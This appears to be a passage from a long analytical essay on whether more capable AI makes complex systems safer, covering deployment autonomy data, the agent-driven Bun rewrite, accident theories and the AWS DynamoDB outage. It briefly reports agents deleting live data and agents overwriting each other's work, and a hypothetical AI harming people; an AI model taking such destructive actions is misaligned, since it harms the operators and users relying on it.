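The most ambitious users seem to have extended their tasks about as fast as capability grew, and everyone else much more slowly. The comparison is rough, because an agent's actions and minutes don't correspond directly to hours of human work, and faster models finish the same job in less time. The price of a session is probably closest to METR's measure, because freelancers charge more for longer jobs, and it shows the widest gap between growth in tasks and growth in capability. But the number of people using Claude Code doubled between January and mid-February 2026, and beginners tend to start with small tasks, so the average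 could stay level even if every user took on harder work. The study of session prices also leaves out agents that run without a person at the keyboard, which may do the largest tasks.

AI agents still fail more often at harder work, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic cuts AI productivity forecasts in half*, which reports on conversations with Claude from November 2025. If tasks were growing harder as fast as AI grew more capable, the success rate should therefore stay flat, but it has risen. *When AI builds itself* reports a success rate of 76% on the most open-ended problems of Anthropic's own staff in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months. Success also became more common in the seven months of sessions behind the price estimates. This is the best evidence against the premise that tasks keep pace with capability, at least for software, but it concerns reliability rather than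 robustness.

The reliability of these figures depends on their source, and all of them come from the company that sells Claude. Software logged the actions and minutes. Claude rated the difficulty, value and success of the work by reading transcripts. Employees estimated the 27% figure for new work in a survey that was not anonymous.

Anthropic concludes that there is a "deployment overhang", meaning that people let its models do less on their own than the models could handle. This gap is an unplanned safety margin, and it may not last. The longest stretches of work grew steadily between model releases, when capability didn't change, which Anthropic attributes partly to growing trust. New users let Claude Code act without approving each step in about 20% of sessions, while users with 750 sessions of experience do so in more than 40%. The experienced users also interrupt more often, in 9%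 of Claude's turns compared with 5% for new users, so they haven't stopped watching. But among customers who build their own agents on Claude, people were involved in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks and only 67% on complex ones.

If the tasks people give AI lag behind its capability only because adoption is slow, that gap could disappear when progress slows. Suppose people always give AI tasks as long as the best model's 50% horizon a year earlier, meaning the task length at which it succeeded half the time. If horizons double every four months, today's horizon is eight times as long as those tasks, and about 8% of them fail, assuming the chance of failure is constant throughout a task. That share stays the same however capable the models become, as long as horizons keep doubling at that rate. If progress slows to one doubling a year and the delay stays the same, today's horizon is only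 twice as long as the tasks, and 29% fail, unless people notice the extra failures and hold back.

### Half a million lines in eleven days

An average also hides the largest projects, and one of the largest described in detail is the port of Bun from the language Zig to another, Rust. Bun runs JavaScript programs outside a web browser, and people download it more than 22 million times a month. Zig leaves programmers to release memory themselves, and mistakes in doing so had caused a long series of crashes and leaks in Bun. Rust's compiler rejects many of these mistakes before the program can run. But Bun had 535,496 lines of Zig, and its creator, Jarred Sumner, estimates in *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (2026) that a small team would have needed a full year to translate them, with no time for other fixes.

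In May 2026 he did it in 11 days with an unreleased version of Claude Fable 5.

1. He spent about three hours working out with Claude how each pattern in Zig should look in Rust, and had agents record for every piece of data how long the program needs it.
2. He tried the method on three files before starting on all 1,448.
3. For each file, one agent wrote the translation. At least two others looked for faults in it, with instructions to assume that it was wrong.
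4. Agents then corrected the code until it compiled, and went on until it passed Bun's existing tests, which make about a million separate checks.

Up to 64 agents worked at once. Two minutes into the first full run, they began overwriting each other's work with shared version-control commands, so Sumner had the instructions changed to forbid those commands. When he found bad code, he usually fixed the process that produced it and let the agents redo the work.

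The port partly supports the law of stretched systems. Sumner had planned to deal with the crashes through stricter coding rules, but within days of a better model's arrival he had committed to a job he had considered impractical. However, he used the new capability to eliminate a whole class of failures, and he deliberately kept Bun's behaviour the same. The job was also less complex than a year of a team's work suggests, because it came with a thorough test of the result and, unlike METR's long tasks, could be divided neatly into parts.

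Sumner works for Anthropic, which bought Bun in December 2025, and his account is the main source for all this. His estimate that human engineers would need a year may be too low, because The Pragmatic Engineer's *What can we learn from Bun’s rapid Rust rewrite with AI?* notes that rewrites planned for nine months can take more than two years. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) puts the cost at about $165,000 at Anthropic's list prices. He reports that Claude Code has run on the Rust version since 17 June and that barely anyone noticed the change. That is a good sign, but he was writing on 8 July, and three weeks is too short a time for rare failures to appear.

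### Work that stays the same size

Many automated tasks never grow much. Lifts once had human operators and now run automatically, but they still only have to carry people between the floors of a building, so decades of better engineering could go into making them dependable and cheap. Similarly, a company wants its payroll to pay the right people the right amounts on the right day, and would gain nothing from making it ten times as complicated.

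Other work has no fixed limit because somebody is always trying to do better. The bank's fraud screening must keep up with criminals, who also have AI. The bank also competes with other banks in managing cash, where a slightly faster or cleverer system wins business even if the old one worked perfectly. So the premise that tasks grow as fast as capability is most plausible where people compete, and much less plausible where customers just want a job done. Most large organisations have both kinds of work, and the bank's trouble began when it connected the two.

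Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, doubt the premise for a different reason. In *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, they argue that AI spreads slowly wherever mistakes are dangerous. They had earlier listed about 50 uses of software that makes decisions about people by predicting what they will do, such as whether a defendant will reoffend. Most still relied on simple, decades-old statistical methods. More complex models are harder to test for every situation that will arise, and regulators often insist on such tests.

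The medical software company Epic sold hospitals a tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It seemed accurate in the company's own tests, but in hospitals it missed two thirds of cases and gave doctors many false alarms. It based its predictions partly on whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, which doctors do once they suspect an infection. Narayanan and Kapoor treat the failure as a reason for slow adoption, but it also shows that hospitals' caution doesn't always keep them from adopting a fragile tool.

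They also point out that using AI is different from relying on it. In August 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI, but it accounted for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. Factories took nearly forty years to benefit fully from electricity because owners first had to redesign buildings, jobs and training around it. The AI figures predate agents that work for hours, and software companies have since adopted AI much faster. The argument is still persuasive for hospitals and courts, where obstacles other than the technology have always slowed adoption.

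Narayanan's July 2026 lecture, *What will be left for us to work on?* (AI as Normal Technology), argues that an AI agent can, for now, have any two of three properties: it can be general-purpose, do high-stakes work, or run without people. If operators accepted that limit, they would avoid the most dangerous combination, which is all three together. But he also says that many companies rushed to automate their processes and are now discovering the consequences, including agents that deleted live data.

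The same lecture contains some of the best support for stretching. Narayanan estimates that each of the many new programming tools since machine code made programmers nearly ten times as productive. Software employment still grew roughly 10,000-fold, because the amount of code to write grew faster than their productivity. But more code is not necessarily more complex code. Narayanan speculates that AI will lead people to replace software shared by billions with programs made for a single team. That could make software less fragile, unless the same model wrote all the programs.

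### Keeping a margin when rivals do not

Where work can grow, someone has to maintain a safety margin by choosing to hold the work below what the AI can handle and continuing to pay for the unused capability. Competition makes this expensive, because a rival that gives up its margin looks faster and cheaper until something goes wrong.

Liability makes operators pay for the damage they do to others. In the earlier model, an operator that bore only a third of the cost accepted a failure rate of 13%, and one that bore all of it accepted 5%. Every bank in a country faces the same courts, so competition doesn't weaken liability directly. But a company can't pay more than it has. A small payments firm with $20 million in capital treats a $50 million failure as a $20 million one, and can undercut a larger bank that would have to pay in full. Compulsory insurance would narrow this gap if insurers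 could estimate the risk of failures that have never happened.

Regulation also applies equally to competitors, and it can require a margin. After the Flash Crash of 2010, in which automated trading is thought to have played a part, new rules on American markets included circuit breakers, which halt trading when prices move too far. Circuit breakers work just as well when trading programs become more capable, because they limit the damage without anyone having to understand the programs. Regulation is weakest against rivals in countries with looser rules, and in new kinds of work that have no rules yet. Narayanan and Kapoor also mention the worry that existing rules for high-risk AI are so onerous that they could lead to runaway bureaucracy.

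A company can adopt staged release by itself. The bank would send 1% of its payments through new software, then 10%, then all of them, and stop if anything went wrong. This works well against ordinary defects but much less well against rare conditions. If a clearing network sends a duplicate of its backlog once in ten years, a two-week trial has about one chance in 260 of including the day it happens.

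Waiting is also easy to skip. The blog Surfing Complexity discusses an outage at Salesforce, a large supplier of business software. Although there was no emergency, an engineer made a change through an emergency procedure, which bypassed the usual review and staged release. Salesforce said it had disciplined the engineer. Surfing Complexity objects that the company never explained what pressure had made the shortcut attractive, which is the kind of pressure Rasmussen's model describes. Many of Salesforce's systems enforced staging automatically, but this one still relied on people to follow the rule. Automatic enforcement is harder to weaken when people are busy, though managers can still switch it off.

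Software companies also use error budgets, a practice that Google's engineers made popular. A company sets a limit on how much failure it will tolerate, and when it reaches that limit it stops releasing new features until the next period. Suppose the bank handles 10 million payments a month and aims to get 99.99% of them right. Its error budget is then 1,000 failed payments. If each new release causes 100 failures on average, the bank can make ten releases before it has to stop and make repairs.

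If the bank gets better agents, whose releases cause only ten failures each, the same budget allows 100 releases a month, and 1,000 payments still fail. An error budget limits failures, but a company that uses its whole budget turns every gain in skill into more frequent releases, in line with the law of stretched systems. Customers get a safer service only if the bank also tightens its target. At 99.999%, the budget is 100 failures, and the better agents can make ten releases a month, as many as the old ones did.

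An error budget also counts only failures that have already happened. If the doubled backlog results in 400,000 wrong payments in one morning, the bank will have used up more than 33 years' allowance of errors before the rule can stop anything. Until that morning, its record might have looked excellent, and the rule would have allowed it to keep adding features.

A rival that aims for 99.9% instead of 99.99% can allow ten times as many failures, so it can release ten times as often. Most customers would never notice the extra failures, since only one payment in a thousand would fail. But the bank's managers would notice the rival's new features and would probably start to ask whether 99.99% was necessary. A regulator could prevent this by setting one target for all banks, but it would have to tighten the target every time the agents improved.

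## Whether enough skill could remove failure from complex systems

Suppose the bank resists its rivals, keeps its target and puts the best possible engineers in charge of its software. Some accident researchers would still expect a disaster eventually, because they blame the worst failures on complexity itself. If they are right, some robustness risk will remain however skilled the engineers are. If the worst failures instead come from ordinary design mistakes, enough skill might remove nearly all of the risk.

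### Normal accidents

The sociologist Charles Perrow made the best-known case for blaming accidents on complexity in his 1984 book *Normal Accidents*, written after the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. The pumps that supplied water to the plant's steam generators stopped. Backup pumps started automatically, but maintenance workers had left the valves on their pipes closed, and a paper tag covered one of the lamps that would have shown this. A relief valve then opened to lower the pressure, as designed, but stuck open. A control room lamp suggested that the valve had closed, because the lamp showed only the signal sent to the valve, not the valve's position. The operators concluded that the reactor had too much water and cut back the emergency cooling. About half of the core melted.

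None of these faults was serious by itself. Perrow argued that such accidents are bound to happen in systems with two properties. One is interactive complexity, meaning that parts affect each other in ways the designers did not plan and the operators cannot see at the time. The other is tight coupling, which leaves no time to work out what is happening. A university is complex, but a timetable mistake does little harm because the staff have weeks to fix it. A dam is tightly coupled, but engineers understand how its few parts interact. A nuclear plant has both properties. Perrow called its accidents normal because they follow from the plant's structure, not because they are frequent.

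Perrow doubted that better organisation could solve the problem. When something unforeseen happens, operators need freedom to improvise, but in a tightly coupled plant they must also follow orders drilled in advance, and he thought no organisation could demand both. Extra safety devices may not help either, since each one is another part that can interact with the rest.

Perrow wrote about human operators, and both of his properties depend on who is operating the system. An AI system that can analyse the whole design at once might easily foresee an interaction that no person could. A failure that spreads in two seconds leaves a person no time to act, but a fast monitoring program has plenty. His theory therefore allows that a plant of fixed design could become safer under far better operators. It implies that accidents will continue if designs keep becoming too complex or too fast for the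 people or machines that run them, which is the counterargument's premise about relative complexity. For example, if the bank uses its agents' speed to route payments faster, the agents may also have too little time to stop a failure.

Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, including Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts and Gene Rochlin, studied organisations that ran dangerous technology with very few accidents. They found that when the flight deck of an American aircraft carrier got busy, decisions passed from the usual chain of command to whoever knew most about the problem, and even a junior sailor could stop a landing. The ordinary hierarchy returned when the work slowed. The crews therefore seemed to combine centralised and decentralised control, which Perrow thought incompatible. They also trained constantly, had several people check the same thing, and treated small errors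 as warnings.

The political scientist Scott Sagan compared the two theories in *The Limits of Safety* (1993), using the history of American nuclear weapons. This was a hard test for Perrow's theory, because the armed forces had money, discipline and very strong reasons to be careful, and no accident had ever caused a nuclear explosion. But Sagan found many near misses. During the Cuban missile crisis in October 1962, a guard at an air base in Duluth, Minnesota, shot at a figure climbing the fence, probably a bear, and set off sabotage alarms at other bases in the region. At Volk Field in Wisconsin, someone had wired the alarm wrongly, so it rang the take-off bell, and pilots ran to fighters armed with nuclear weapons. An officer stopped them by driving onto the runway with his lights flashing.

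Sagan judged that Perrow's theory explained more of what he found than the Berkeley group's did. Safety devices had caused some of the trouble, as the linked alarms did at Volk Field, and units often hid mistakes to avoid blame instead of learning from them. But no accidental war followed, so a defender of the Berkeley group can reply that the safeguards worked. Both theories are hard to refute, because Perrow's supporters can attribute a clean record to luck, and the Berkeley group's supporters can stop calling an organisation highly reliable once it has had an accident. Sagan's evidence does count against the idea that care and money are enough to prevent strange interactions, but it is much weaker evidence about how rare they would become under far better designers.

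### Faults that designers could have prevented

Leveson instead criticizes the high-reliability research for confusing reliability with safety. A gun that fires reliably is safe in an empty desert but not in a crowded shopping centre. She writes that most major accidents happen while a system is operating with high reliability. She also warns against learning only from success, because a long run without losses makes people believe the risk has fallen when only their perception has changed.

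On her account, accidents happen when the system as a whole fails to control a hazard, and engineers can often fix that by changing the design. At Three Mile Island, for example, a lamp connected to the valve itself would have shown that it was open. Blocking hazardous states directly, as the bank's limit on transfers would, answers much of Perrow's argument, because countless paths may lead to only a few kinds of disaster. This approach works less well against hazards nobody has thought of.

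Almost any accident also looks preventable afterwards, when investigators know which warning signals mattered. In *How Complex Systems Fail*, Cook (1998) calls this hindsight bias the main obstacle to investigating accidents that involve skilled people. The treatise is a list of 18 short propositions and is now a standard text among software engineers as well as doctors. In Cook's account, a complex system always contains flaws, each too small to cause a catastrophe by itself. The system keeps running because it has backups and because people work around the flaws. A catastrophe happens when several flaws combine, so Cook thinks it is a mistake to look for a single root cause, and Leveson agrees.

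Skill could weaken Cook's reasons for expecting flaws to persist. He says that cost is the main obstacle to removing them, and that people also find it hard to see in advance how a small flaw might contribute to an accident. AI labour may be cheap, and if catastrophes require several flaws at once, as Cook holds, removing flaws reduces the opportunities for catastrophe more than proportionally. A system with 100 flaws has 161,700 possible combinations of three, while a system with 10 has 120, so removing nine flaws in ten removes more than 99.9% of the opportunities for a three-flaw accident. Cook's premise therefore supports the view that skill could remove most failures from a fixed system, but the gain disappears if the system grows until it contains 100 flaws again.

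Cook also expects new flaws to replace old ones. Repairs after an accident usually make a system more complex and more tightly coupled, and new technology often removes frequent small failures while creating rare large ones. Suppose automation prevents 50 small errors a year that each cost the bank $10,000, but adds a 5% chance each year of a failure that costs $20 million. The bank saves $500,000 a year but takes on an expected loss of $1 million a year. It has about a 60% chance of avoiding the large failure for the first ten years, and its managers would then have ten years of evidence that the change was a success. Cook presents such trades as common but doesn't measure their frequency, so his treatise explains how skilled engineers could make a system more fragile without showing that they usually do.

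### Protection against the expected fire

Carlson and Doyle make a more mathematical version of the claim that improvement creates new weaknesses. In *Highly Optimized Tolerance*, they argue that systems designed for high performance become robust to the disturbances their designers expected and very sensitive to others. Engineers call such systems "robust yet fragile". Their example is an imaginary forest on a grid, where each square holds a tree or is empty. A spark lands on one square, and if it hits a tree, the fire burns that tree and every tree connected to it through neighbouring squares. The forester wants as many trees as possible to survive on average.

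If the forester plants at random, planting more trees helps only up to a point. Once about 59% of the squares are full, the trees join into a cluster that spans the forest, and a single spark can burn most of it. A forester who knows where sparks tend to land can do much better by leaving lines of empty squares as firebreaks. Carlson and Doyle found layouts on a 32-by-32 grid in which more than 90% of the squares still held a tree after the average fire.

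The best layout has small patches where sparks are common and large ones where they are rare. Newman, Girvan and Farmer (2002), in *Optimal design, robustness, and risk aversion*, derived the rule for how large each patch should be. In two dimensions it is:

patch area ∝ (probability of a spark)^(−2/3)

Suppose a forest has two halves of equal size, and sparks are 1,000 times as common in the north as in the south. The rule makes the southern patches 100 times as large, so the forester might choose patches of 1 hectare in the north and 100 hectares in the south. Then the climate changes, and sparks become 1,000 times as common in the south as in the north. The table compares this forester with one who ignores the pattern of sparks and another who can build ten times as much firebreak.

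| Layout | Average fire, sparks as expected | Average fire, pattern reversed |
|---|---|---|
| Patches tuned to the known pattern | 1.1 hectares | 100 hectares |
| Equal patches, same length of firebreak | 3.3 hectares | 3.3 hectares |
| Tuned patches, ten times the firebreak | 0.011 hectares | 1 hectare |

Compared with equal patches, tuning cuts the expected fire to a third of the size but makes the fire under the reversed pattern 30 times as large. "Robust yet fragile" describes this trade-off but leaves out the absolute size of the losses. In the last row, with ten times as much firebreak, the reversed pattern still makes the average fire about 90 times larger, so the forest is as fragile as before in relative terms. But this forester loses less when the pattern reverses than the first forester lost when everything went as planned. If greater skill means that protection takes fewer resources,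 it can reduce the damage from surprises without removing the trade-off, as long as the forester puts the saved resources into more protection.

In a tuned forest, one tree growing in a firebreak can also let fire cross into the next patch, while one extra tree in a random forest makes little difference. Carlson and Doyle say that a designer can guard against such flaws by accepting a lower yield. Newman and his co-authors calculated how much yield is lost through a related kind of caution, in which a forester minds one huge fire more than many small ones that burn the same total area. On a larger grid, the average yield fell from 0.904 to 0.900 for a cautious forester and 0.888 for a very cautious one, and the largest fires became much rarer. They only conjecture that caution also protects against gaps in firebreaks and changed spark patterns, but the example with two halves supports them.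 About 20% more firebreak would be enough to cut the southern patches from 100 hectares to 10, and the average fire under the reversed pattern would also shrink to about 10 hectares.

The trade-off nearly vanishes in a very large forest. *Highly optimized tolerance and power laws in dense and sparse resource regimes* points out that firebreaks can take up almost no land and still divide such a forest into patches too small to matter, wherever the sparks land. In a forest of 10,000 by 10,000 squares, a firebreak every 100 squares in each direction uses about 2% of the land and limits any fire to a ten-thousandth of the forest. The paper treats this as a flaw in how the model represents the resources needed to stop fires. Whether AI-built systems must be robust yet fragile therefore depends partly on the resources needed to protect them, which we can't learn from the forest model.

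Carlson and Doyle write that their model is "emphatically not meant to realistically represent any specific system". They point to similar features in computer networks, power grids and living cells, but that is an analogy. Even real forests don't follow the model closely. A tenfold increase in size makes fires about 32 times rarer in the version that Newman and his co-authors solved, but only about three times rarer in the data they cite on real fires.

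### A theorem about feedback

For some simple systems, the trade-off is a theorem. A feedback system measures its own error and corrects it, as an autopilot does when wind pushes an aircraft off course. Some disturbances are slow, like a steady change in the wind, and others are fast, like vibration. Let *S(ω)* be the factor by which feedback multiplies a disturbance of frequency *ω*. A value of 0.5 halves the disturbance and a value of 2 doubles it. The engineer Hendrik Bode proved that, under certain conditions:

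∫ ln |S(ω)| dω = 0, over all frequencies from zero to infinity

The logarithm is negative where feedback reduces a disturbance and positive where it amplifies one, so the negative and positive parts must balance. If an engineer halves disturbances over a band of frequencies 10 units wide, the total there is −6.9. The system must then double disturbances over another 10 units, enlarge them by 10% over about 73 units, or do something equivalent. Engineers call this the waterbed effect, because pushing a waterbed down in one place raises it elsewhere. A more skilled engineer can choose which frequencies are amplified but can't eliminate the amplification.

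*Bode's Sensitivity Integral Constraints* (Emami-Naeini and de Roover, 2019) gives the conditions under which reducing disturbances at some frequencies must be balanced by amplifying them at others. The system must be linear, meaning that twice the disturbance produces twice the response, and its rules must not change over time. It must also be stable without feedback, and its response must fade quickly enough at high frequencies. If the system is unstable without feedback, as some fighter aircraft are, amplification must outweigh reduction. In one of the paper's examples, the response fades more slowly, and feedback reduces disturbances more at low frequencies than it amplifies them at high ones.

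Payment software meets hardly any of these conditions. It isn't linear, because a second copy of a message may have no effect or may cause a chain of errors. Its rules also change with every release. So Bode's theorem doesn't prove that making the bank more robust in one way must make it more fragile in another.

Even where such trade-offs do hold, engineers can put the fragility where it does little harm. Khammash (2016), in *An engineering viewpoint on biological robustness*, describes how telephone engineers in the 1920s struggled with amplifiers whose strength drifted so much that somebody had to adjust them every hour. In 1927 Harold Black of Bell Labs solved the problem by feeding part of the output back into the input, with its sign reversed. The amplification became:

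A / (1 + Aβ)

Here *A* is the unreliable strength of the original amplifier, and two resistors, which are simple and stable, set *β*. With *A* = 100,000 and *β* = 0.1, the result is 9.999. Halving *A* lowers it only to 9.998, but raising *β* by a tenth lowers it to 9.09. Black had shifted the amplifier's sensitivity from *A*, which varied, to *β*, which hardly ever did. *Cell Lineages and the Logic of Proliferative Control*, a study of how tissues regulate their growth, makes the general point that "control is not about eliminating fragility, but managing it".

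A superhuman engineer might achieve something like this at the bank. A limit on hourly transfers makes the bank less sensitive to errors in its fraud rules and more sensitive to the limit it chose, which it can check and which changes only when somebody changes it. The engineer still has to know which parts of the world will stay fixed, as Black did with resistors, and could get this wrong, as the bank's original engineers did with the date format.

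### Every system has a limit

David Woods, who formulated the law of stretched systems, argues more broadly that any system that adapts to events, whether a cell, a fire brigade or a company, has finite resources and can therefore handle only a finite range of events. The world keeps changing, partly because other people adapt to whatever the system does, so events beyond that range will eventually occur. A brittle system collapses suddenly at its limit, while a system with what Woods calls graceful extensibility can stretch when a surprise pushes it near or past that limit.

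For example, experienced city fire commanders try never to have every crew at work at the same time. If they ask for more crews only once the need is certain, help arrives too late because the fire grows faster than the crews can get there. Woods sees a conflict between this kind of reserve and optimal efficiency, since an idle crew looks wasteful on an ordinary day. He calls it decompensation when problems multiply faster than a system can respond and use up its capacity to cope.

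The first half of Woods's claim is hard to dispute, since even a superintelligent system would have limited computers, time and information. The second half is also plausible, but it doesn't specify how often events exceed the limit. Suppose the bank's agents could handle disturbances ten times as large as they can now. The bank's failures would fall only to a third if disturbances that large are a third as common, but would almost disappear if they are a thousandth as common. Woods's argument establishes that risk never reaches zero, which most defenders of the objection would accept, but not that risk stays level as capability grows. For risk to stay level, the bank would have to keep taking on work with larger surprises.

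### How Amazon lost a database address

An outage in October 2025 at AWS, Amazon's cloud business, is a case that all of these theories need to explain. AWS employs some of the world's most experienced engineers of large systems, and resilience was a specific design goal of the automation that failed. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* (2025) describes what happened in its northern Virginia region on the night of 19 October.

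DynamoDB is a database service that many companies and many of Amazon's own services rely on. Programs find it through the domain name system (DNS), which translates names into the network addresses of machines. DynamoDB runs on a huge and changing collection of machines, so AWS has to keep hundreds of thousands of DNS records up to date. The outage began in the automation that updates those records.

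1. A program called the Planner regularly writes a new plan that lists which machines should receive traffic.
2. Three copies of another program, the Enactor, work independently in separate locations. Each takes the latest plan and writes it into the DNS records, one address after another. Before it starts, it checks once that its plan is newer than the last one applied.
3. That night one Enactor ran into unusual delays and had to keep retrying. Meanwhile the Planner produced many newer plans, and a second Enactor quickly applied one of them.
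4. The slow Enactor finally reached DynamoDB's main regional address and overwrote the new plan with its old one. Its check had been correct at the start but was now out of date.
5. The second Enactor had finished and was deleting very old plans. It deleted the one that the slow Enactor had just applied, and DynamoDB's main address in the region no longer led anywhere.
6. The deletion left the records in an inconsistent state, and no Enactor could apply another plan. Engineers had to repair the records by hand.

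Programmers call this a race condition, a flaw whose effects depend on which program acts first. Such flaws are hard to find by testing because the number of possible orders of events grows so quickly. The steps of two ten-step programs can interleave in 184,756 ways, and those of three in about 5.5 trillion.

The engineers identified the problem within an hour and restored the records in a little over two and a half hours. The consequences lasted almost twelve hours longer. EC2, the AWS service that rents out virtual servers, manages its physical machines through temporary leases, which it renews using DynamoDB. While the database was unreachable, the leases slowly expired. When it came back, EC2 tried to renew so many leases at once that the attempts timed out, which added more renewals to the queue. AWS calls this "congestive collapse" and says it had no established procedure for recovering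 from it. Engineers tried several remedies before they slowed the incoming work and restarted some of the machines that managed the leases.

New servers could then start, but a backlog delayed their network settings. Automatic health checks tested some of these servers before the settings arrived, so they repeatedly removed working equipment from service and put it back. The extra load slowed the health checks, which triggered an automatic failover, a mechanism that moves traffic away from a location that seems to have failed. The failover removed more capacity until engineers switched it off. The outage also crippled the messaging service Signal for hours, according to heise online's *AWS Outage* (2025).

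AWS attributed the outage to a hidden flaw in the DNS automation. The outage is evidence that automation built by very good human engineers can still fail. AWS does not mention AI-written code, so the outage isn't evidence about how well AI writes software.

Perrow's supporters can point out that AWS ran three Enactors to make the system more dependable, and that the flaw arose from the interaction between two of them. The health checks and the failover were also safety devices, and they made the outage worse. Leveson's side can reply that race conditions are a familiar mistake. If the Enactor had repeated its check and overwritten the plan in a single operation that no other program could interrupt, the old plan would not have replaced the new one. A formal model that covered every order of events could have exposed the flaw, and an AI engineer that routinely built such models might well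 have prevented this outage.

Fixing the race condition beforehand might not have prevented the next outage. The problem with the leases would have remained, and any other long enough interruption of DynamoDB could have triggered it. That problem closely matches Woods's description of decompensation. To find it in advance, someone would have had to ask what happens when all the machines in the region need new leases at once. AWS is now building tests of that recovery process. It also switched off the Planner and the Enactors worldwide until it could fix the race condition and add more protection against incorrect plans, and it is limiting how much capacity one failover can remove. That limit would also help against many other causes, including some that nobody has identified.

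### Would a superhuman engineer still fail?

The objection is about AI systems that would be far better than human engineers like Amazon's. In 2025 a blogger argued that even a superintelligent AI would continue to make serious mistakes, because there is always a harder problem. On this view, people gain theoretical knowledge mostly by trying things and recording what happened. An AI system that attempts something radically new has no such record to learn from, so it has to fail at first, as people do. The blogger warned that an AI system experimenting with very advanced physics might kill everyone by accident.

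One reader replied that errors at the limits of ability may not matter. Andrew Wiles's first proof of Fermat's Last Theorem contained a mistake, but people who make such mistakes are still vastly superior to chimpanzees in a conflict. The reader also thought that existing human knowledge contains a lot of undiscovered know-how, so an AI system could do many new things correctly on the first try. And the tasks that matter may involve little of the world's complexity. The reader had in mind an AI system that planned to harm people, but the same reasoning applies to payroll, which a superhuman engineer could probably make almost faultless even if much harder problems existed elsewhere.

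The blogger's argument shows that an AI system can always find a problem beyond its ability, but not that anyone will give it such problems or that failing at them will do much damage. A scientist who fails in a laboratory, for example, usually tries again. The argument is therefore about frontier tasks, and it depends on the separate premise that people will keep giving AI systems those tasks. The first reader supports part of that premise by also remarking that people will fix the failures they can anticipate until only those they can't anticipate are left, and will take each year without an accident as evidence that nothing will go wrong. Leveson describes this same overconfidence.

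A second reader expected mistakes to almost disappear above some extreme level of intelligence, because an AI system that intelligent could simulate the world before it acted. A simulation may contain millions of identical objects that follow the same rules, so it needs far less data than an ordinary statistical model with as many parts. The system could simulate atoms to learn how molecules behave, use a simpler model of molecules to simulate cells, and continue in this way up to people and societies.

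This argument is serious where the same few rules govern everything, and engineers already crash simulated cars before they build real ones. But predicting what a system will do requires knowing its current state as well as its rules. All air obeys the same physics, yet a forecaster still has to measure where the air is and how fast it is moving.

In *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience*, a post for the research group AI Impacts, Heninger and Johnson (2023) use chaos theory to argue that some abilities have limits that no amount of intelligence can overcome. In a chaotic system, uncertainty grows exponentially. Weather forecasts are fairly good for a few days, but after about ten days they are worse than a guess based on the local historical climate. Suppose a forecast's error doubles every day and the forecast becomes useless after ten days, when the error is about 1,000 times its initial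 size. If a superintelligence measured the atmosphere 1,000 times more accurately, its forecasts would be useful for 20 days. Measuring a million times more accurately would extend that to 30. Even perfect instruments would not remove the uncertainty that quantum physics imposes on atoms, and chaos can amplify that too.

Heninger and Johnson's argument is convincing for systems that are known to be chaotic, but they say that chaos is harder to prove in the messier systems people care about most. They also accept that the statistics of a chaotic system are sometimes predictable even when its exact course is not. This matters for robustness because an engineer building a sea wall needs to know how high storms can get, but not when the next one will come. Similarly, the bank needs software that copes with a clearing network sending its backlog twice, whichever morning that happens. Chaos therefore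 limits forecasting much more than it limits robust design, except where the statistics themselves change unpredictably, which Heninger and Johnson say can also happen. In that case, the sea wall is the wrong height for the new storms, and sparks land in the forester's large patches.

The reader who trusted simulation conceded only that an AI system can't simulate a more intelligent one without in effect building it. The bank could face a similar difficulty in its competitive work, because the AI systems of criminals and rival banks may be about as capable as its own and will keep adjusting to what it does. Those systems improve too, so better engineering gives the bank no lasting advantage in predicting them, and surprises could continue in this work at every level of capability.

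## What automated software engineering has done to defects and outages

Software engineers have handed more of their work to AI than almost any other profession has, so their records are the closest we have to a field test of the two arguments. The most detailed record comes from a company that told its engineers to double their output.

### A company that doubled its output

In June 2025 the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company asked for AI to be used to double the number of merged pull requests per engineer within a year. A pull request is a proposed change to a program that colleagues can review before it is merged into the shared code. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 of the company's developers and their 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. The company gave the researchers, most of them at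 Carnegie Mellon and Stanford, access to its data but took no part in the analysis.

The average developer at the company opened 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, or 2.09 times as many. The number of active developers also grew, so total pull requests rose to 3.1 times their earlier level. By then, the company labelled about 90% of pull requests as AI-written. The researchers attribute only part of the growth to AI. They compared each developer's output before and after adopting AI with colleagues' output in the same months, and estimate that AI multiplied output by about 1.46. Developers chose when to start using the tools and how much to use them, so the exact figure is uncertain.

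Quality did not visibly collapse. Developers merged 91% of pull requests at the start and 85% at the end. The share of pull requests that were reverts, which undo an earlier change, fell slightly. He and colleagues estimate that, at the level of AI use in April 2026, each developer opened 1.8 times as many pull requests as before but 1.4 times as many reverts, so reverts per pull request fell by about 22%.

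The changes also became larger. Each developer changed roughly 2.2 times as many lines as before, so reverts per line fell by nearly 40%. Consistent with the counterargument, larger changes offset part of that improvement, but not all of it.

Reverts are a crude measure of defects, because engineers often repair a bad change instead of undoing it. Pull requests that fixed bugs grew to 2.6 times their earlier level per developer, faster than new features or changes in general. Developers may have been fixing old bugs or new ones that AI had introduced, but He and colleagues had no records of reported bugs to show which. They did find that in the two weeks after merging an AI-written change, developers were no more likely to open a bug fix in the same part of the code than a new feature. That is mildly reassuring, but the check misses bugs that a colleague fixed or that surfaced later.

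The clearest decline was in human review. The number of pull requests per reviewer doubled. The share that at least one person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share on which a reviewer wrote any comment fell from about 39% to 21%. The share that an AI tool reviewed rose from about 19% to 84%. Research on shared errors suggests that AI reviewers will sometimes miss the same mistakes as AI authors. If so, the company has weakened a safeguard, and the effect would take a long time to show up in its revert rate.

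Other developers also seem to be paying less attention. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers 224 organisations that develop AI or have notable AI projects. Human reviewers' comments per thousand lines of code fell over the period, for both AI-written and other changes. People reviewed AI-written changes less often than other changes, typically by about 8 percentage points, but weighting the figures by contributor removes this gap. The gap may exist because the developers who use AI most get less review for everything they write.

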